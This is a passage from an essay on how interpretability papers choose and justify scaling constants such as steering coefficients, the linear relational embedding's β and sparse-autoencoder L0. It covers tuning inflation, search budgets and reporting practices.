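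Neurons could also give the debate about L0 a real network with a known dictionary, which it has lacked. Researchers could train SAEs on the outputs of a single MLP at many L0 values, then check which value makes the learned directions best match the neurons' output vectors and whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at that value. If no L0 gave a good match, either the neurons are not the right units or the SAE is failing to find them. Shone and Dunlap's method of switching neurons off could help to decide which.

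## How papers choose, report and justify these constants

A reader can test whether a constant hides a wrong model only if the paper reports how the value was chosen. Some papers choose it on separate data, publish scores for every value they tried and measure the error that the constant corrects. Others give only the final value, and later papers may describe that value differently.

### Ways to choose a steering coefficient

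To find a good fixed α to compare with their contextual one, Hsu and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced values for each task on the ten training prompts and kept the most accurate. The values went up to 4 for Qwen and up to 1 for the Llama models, because the two families have vectors of different lengths. Two other experiments used 40 values. In one, the grids went twice as high for a rival method that can only weaken the vector's effect. In the other, which used the record with a gloomy and a cheerful field, the grids also included negative values.

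The fourfold difference between the grids is a unit conversion that the researchers made by hand. The search took about an hour per task on Qwen and nearly three hours on the largest Llama model, while training the contextual coefficients took three to four minutes.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, held out more data. They steered three small models towards the average answers of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam in the World Values Survey, an international poll about topics such as religion, authority and trust. They turned the survey's questions into 600 dilemmas with two options each and set 300 aside for the final test. They built a trial steering vector from 180 of the rest and used the remaining 120 to pick the α between 0 and 0.6 that brought the model closest to the target country. Then they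 rebuilt the vector from all 300 non-test dilemmas, left α unchanged and ran the test.

They say they stopped at 0.6 because above it the quality of the text declines and the model's answers hardly move any further. On the test dilemmas, steering together with a prompt about the country brought the model significantly closer to its target in 22 of 24 combinations of model, country and steering variant.

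Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, use the model's own output to choose α. They steer language-model agents that carry out tasks step by step in simulated settings such as a household and an online shop. The steering vectors come from an agent's past successes and failures on similar tasks. From a set of candidate values, the system picks the largest α that keeps the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without steering within a threshold, ε. This selection takes about 0.13 seconds.

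Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and steering raises the log-odds of the second by α. If the model gives each token a probability of 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.12 at α = 1 and 0.43 at α = 2. If it gives the first token 99 per cent, the divergence is 0.04 at α = 2 and 0.14 at α = 3. With ε = 0.15 and whole-number candidates, the rule picks α = 1 in the first case and α = 3 in the second. The rule therefore applies stronger steering when the model gives one token a high probability, whether or not that token is correct.

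The rule limits how much steering disturbs the output but doesn't check whether the output improves. It also replaces one hand-set number with another. Its description gives neither ε nor the candidate values, so a reader can't reproduce the choice from it.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, defines α as a factor times the largest activation that the concept reaches on the benchmark's detection data. Steering with a factor of 1 is therefore about as strong as the strongest natural example. The benchmark keeps the factor that gets the highest overall score from a judging model for each method and concept. This is fair in one respect, because no method scores poorly due to a badly chosen strength. The selection doesn't inflate the scores if they come from instructions that weren't used to choose the factor, but anyone who uses a method on a new concept has to repeat the search.

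Tuning one constant equally across methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on *AxBench*, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to the reference score of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, by using labelled data to select the features. Poor feature selection had held the method back, and changing the scaling factor could not have fixed that.

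### Nine papers compared

The works in this table show which practices exist but not how common each one is, because they are not a representative sample.

| Work and constant | Value given | Range searched | Data used for the choice | Sensitivity curve shown | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, temperature | One per layer | Multipliers from 0 to 20 | Held-out images | Fitted, not swept | Better calibration |
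| Hernandez and colleagues, β | 2.25 for GPT-J | 21 values, 0 to 5 | The relations in the main results | Yes | Normalization; a measured shortfall in the slope |
| *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, β | One per relation | 0 to 5 | Faithfulness on each relation | Yes, for OLMo-7B | A shared value could disadvantage some relations |
| Rohweder and colleagues, β | One per relation | Six values, 0.5 to 5 | The scored subjects | Not with the main result | The anchor dominates at β = 1 |
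| Hsu and colleagues, fixed α | One per task and model | 20 values, up to 4 or 1 | Ten prompts, apart from the test | For the gloomy and cheerful fields | Vector lengths differ between model families |
| Dang and colleagues, α | One per model and country | 0 to 0.6 | 120 dilemmas, apart from the test | Yes | Higher values harm the text and add little |
| Zhao and colleagues, α | Set while the agent runs | Candidates not listed | Change in the model's output | No | Limits the disturbance |
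| Bao and colleagues, α | Trained | Learning rates and starting sizes | Training pairs | Trained, not swept | A derivation of the learning rates |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L0 | About 200 | From below 100 to at least 750 | Overlap between the SAE's directions | Yes | A low L0 mixes concepts |

Every row of the table gives a reason, but the reasons differ in kind. A reader can check "vector lengths differ" by measuring the vectors, whereas "better calibration" is a goal and would justify any value that achieved it.

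### Tuning on the data that the paper scores

Suppose a model succeeds on half of all prompts whatever the value of α. A researcher tries 20 values on ten prompts and keeps the one with the most successes. If the outcomes are independent, the model succeeds on an average of 7.9 of the ten prompts at that value, so the tuned method appears to have a success rate of 79 per cent. On new prompts it still averages 50 per cent. With 50 prompts, the best of 20 values would average about 63 per cent. Real inflation is usually smaller, because the model tends to succeed on the same prompts at neighbouring values of α.

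Hsu and colleagues tuned α by testing 20 values on ten prompts. They report accuracy on 50 other prompts, so the selection can't inflate it. Tuning on so few prompts could still produce a poor α, which would make fixed steering look worse than it is.

Rohweder and colleagues chose β and the layer from 36 combinations, separately for each relation, using the same subjects that they scored. Those subjects include the ones they used to build the map. Some relations have only 19 subjects, so one lucky answer adds about five percentage points. They acknowledge that the resulting faithfulness is an in-sample estimate. Their main result, a correlation across 28 relations, is less vulnerable to this tuning than the individual scores, because it would stay the same if tuning raised every relation's score by the same amount. But tuning probably helps small relations more, and a repeat with separate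 subjects would show whether this affects the correlation.

### How many values did they try?

The best score from a search also depends on the number of attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best score as a function of the search budget. Let $F(v)$ be the share of trials that score $v$ or less, and $F^-(v)$ the share that score less than $v$. The expected best of $n$ random trials is then

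$$\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F^-(v)^n\big].$$

The published sweep for GPT-J allows a small example. At β = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the map's mean faithfulness is 0.17, 0.43, 0.59, 0.59, 0.55 and 0.52. For $n = 2$, both draws must be β = 0 for the best score to be 0.17, which has a probability of 1 in 36. The best score is 0.59 in 20 of the 36 cases. Working through all the cases gives:

| Values tried | Expected best faithfulness |
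|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.59 |

A rival map with no constant to tune and a faithfulness of 0.52 would beat the LRE if the researcher tried one random β, but lose if they tried two. Dodge and colleagues found real comparisons in which the better model depended on the tuning budget.

The expected score rises quickly here because a wide range of β works well. If a method needed 50 attempts to reach its published score, a reader would know to expect a lower score from a first try on a new model.

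The amount of tuning can differ even between two scores in one paper. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tunes causality by trying about a hundred choices per layer of how many directions to invert, for a vector of 4,096 numbers, but tunes faithfulness only by trying values of β from 0 to 5. It also chooses the layer by causality. The larger search has more chances to find a lucky setting, so a gap between average causality and average faithfulness is partly due to the difference in tuning.

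### How the description of β changed

Hernandez and colleagues wrote that they fixed β "once per LM" (language model) and that this single value was enough for good performance across a range of relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports this correctly and states that it instead uses one β per relation.

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues wrote that the original authors "fit β per relation alongside the layer", and that they were following the same protocol. The original authors chose the layer for each relation, but not β. The 2025 paper, which Rohweder and colleagues also cite, fits both for each relation, so they may have confused the two papers.

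This small slip matters because a single β that works for 47 relations is some evidence of a stable error in the slope, whereas a separate β fitted for each relation is not. Fitting β separately also gives the map more freedom to fit noise. Anyone who compared the newer faithfulness scores with the original ones would wrongly attribute part of the extra tuning's effect to the language model.

The stated reason for β also changed. Hernandez and colleagues pointed to two normalization steps and concluded that their formula "may not be an accurate estimate" of the size of a change. In a footnote, Xia and Kalita state without hedging that β accounts for differences in magnitude "due to layer normalization in the decoder head". They mention only the later of the two steps, which can't explain why β is needed.

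Other papers give different reasons for β or none. The 2025 frequency paper mentions only that the slope is underestimated, not why, and Rohweder and colleagues cite the anchor as the reason. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* gives β = 7 in a footnote as the optimum for its collection of word pairs, which is above 5, where the other searches stopped. A reader's idea of what β is and how large it can be would therefore depend on which paper they read.

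### Explanation and speculation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe this pattern in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They complain that papers often present speculation as explanation, and that later papers repeat it as fact. One of their examples is batch normalization. Its inventors attributed its success to reducing what they called internal covariate shift, and others cited this as established although nobody had shown it. Lipton and Steinhardt still see a place for speculation. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, for keeping an analogy with sexual reproduction in a section on motivation.

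A useful test for a scaling constant is whether its justification could have given the value before anyone tuned it. A derivation can do this, as it did for the R-lens's factor of ½. Taylor's formula also gives a value in advance, β = 1. That prediction fails on GPT-J, and the failure is informative because the formula allows no other value.

An independent measurement estimates the missing quantity without using the score. For example, the slope ratios that Hernandez and colleagues measured in four relations support a value above 1, but not 2.25 in particular.

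Hernandez and colleagues proposed normalization as an explanation after they found the problem. It could be right, but as stated it implies only that the size may be wrong, so it would fit β = 7 or β = 0.5 as well as 2.25. It remains speculation unless it predicts something new, such as how β changes with the angle between subject vectors.

Researchers can also train a constant instead of setting it by hand. Ridge regression learns the size of the matrix along with everything else, and Bao and colleagues train α together with the steering vector. This removes the hand-set number from the formula, but nobody has explained the learned value, and researchers may now be tuning something else by hand.

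The contextual coefficient of Hsu and colleagues has a constant part, $c_0$, which starts at zero. All ten training prompts go into a single update, and training makes at most eight passes, so $c_0$ changes at most eight times. The optimizer, AdamW, moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate each time, and Hsu and colleagues set that rate by hand to 0.5 for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. So $c_0$ can reach about 4 on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. These limits nearly match the upper ends of the grids for fixed α, 4 and 1, so the hand-set learning rates still convert units between the two model families.

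Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that papers credit new ideas for gains that come from tuning. Zhao and colleagues may have done this. On Qwen3-4B, agents averaged 31.4 across four benchmarks with their method, 28.1 without memory and 16.8 with a mean-difference vector for the whole dataset. They attribute the advantage over fixed vectors to retrieving relevant experiences. But the fixed vector could have done so much worse than no vector because it was too strong, and they don't say how they set the strength of the fixed vectors. Running those vectors under the same KL limit as their method would separate the benefit of retrieval from that of the limit.

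### The practical defence

A tool can be useful before anyone can explain its constant. Hernandez and colleagues also tested their maps on prompts that told GPT-J to repeat a falsehood exactly. The model's top answer was the truth in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the map's. Someone who wants to catch such cases needs to know how often the map is right on new prompts, which they can measure on a separate test set without a theory of β.

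Waiting for an explanation would also delay useful results. After six years, researchers in Bayesian deep learning still can't fully explain cold posteriors, but practitioners who cooled their posteriors in the meantime got better predictions. I see no good reason to hold a properly tested steering coefficient to a stricter standard.

This defence covers only conditions like those in the test. A user who took 2.25 from the original paper and applied it to word pairs, where 7 works best, would have had no warning. Good predictions after tuning justify using a map, but the claim that the network itself computes something close to an affine map needs separate evidence.

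### What a paper should report

A paper can justify a constant briefly and without theory. In the LRE paper, Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight examples. They explain that this was the most they could fit on one graphics card, and they show that for most relations the scores level off after about five. A reader therefore knows where the number came from and how much the scores depend on it.

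For a reader to apply the five tests to a scaling constant, a paper should include:

- **The exact formula.** It should show every term that the constant multiplies, including any inside the bias.
- **The whole curve.** This includes the score at the value that theory predicts, usually 1. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should go further.
- **Separate optima.** The best value for each layer, model and group of inputs shows whether the constant is stable. Typical vector lengths show whether any differences are only a matter of units.
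- **Results for each use.** A value that suits prediction may not suit editing. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence that steering with SAE features may not need a low L0, even though sparsity is what most SAE designers aim for.
- **The search.** Readers need to know which data decided the value, which data produced the score, and how many settings each method got, including the simple methods in the comparison.
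- **Predictions and failed repairs.** A paper should say whether an explanation came before or after the tuning, and list the fixes that didn't bring the constant back to 1. The working note on β is useful mainly because it records such failures, although without scores.
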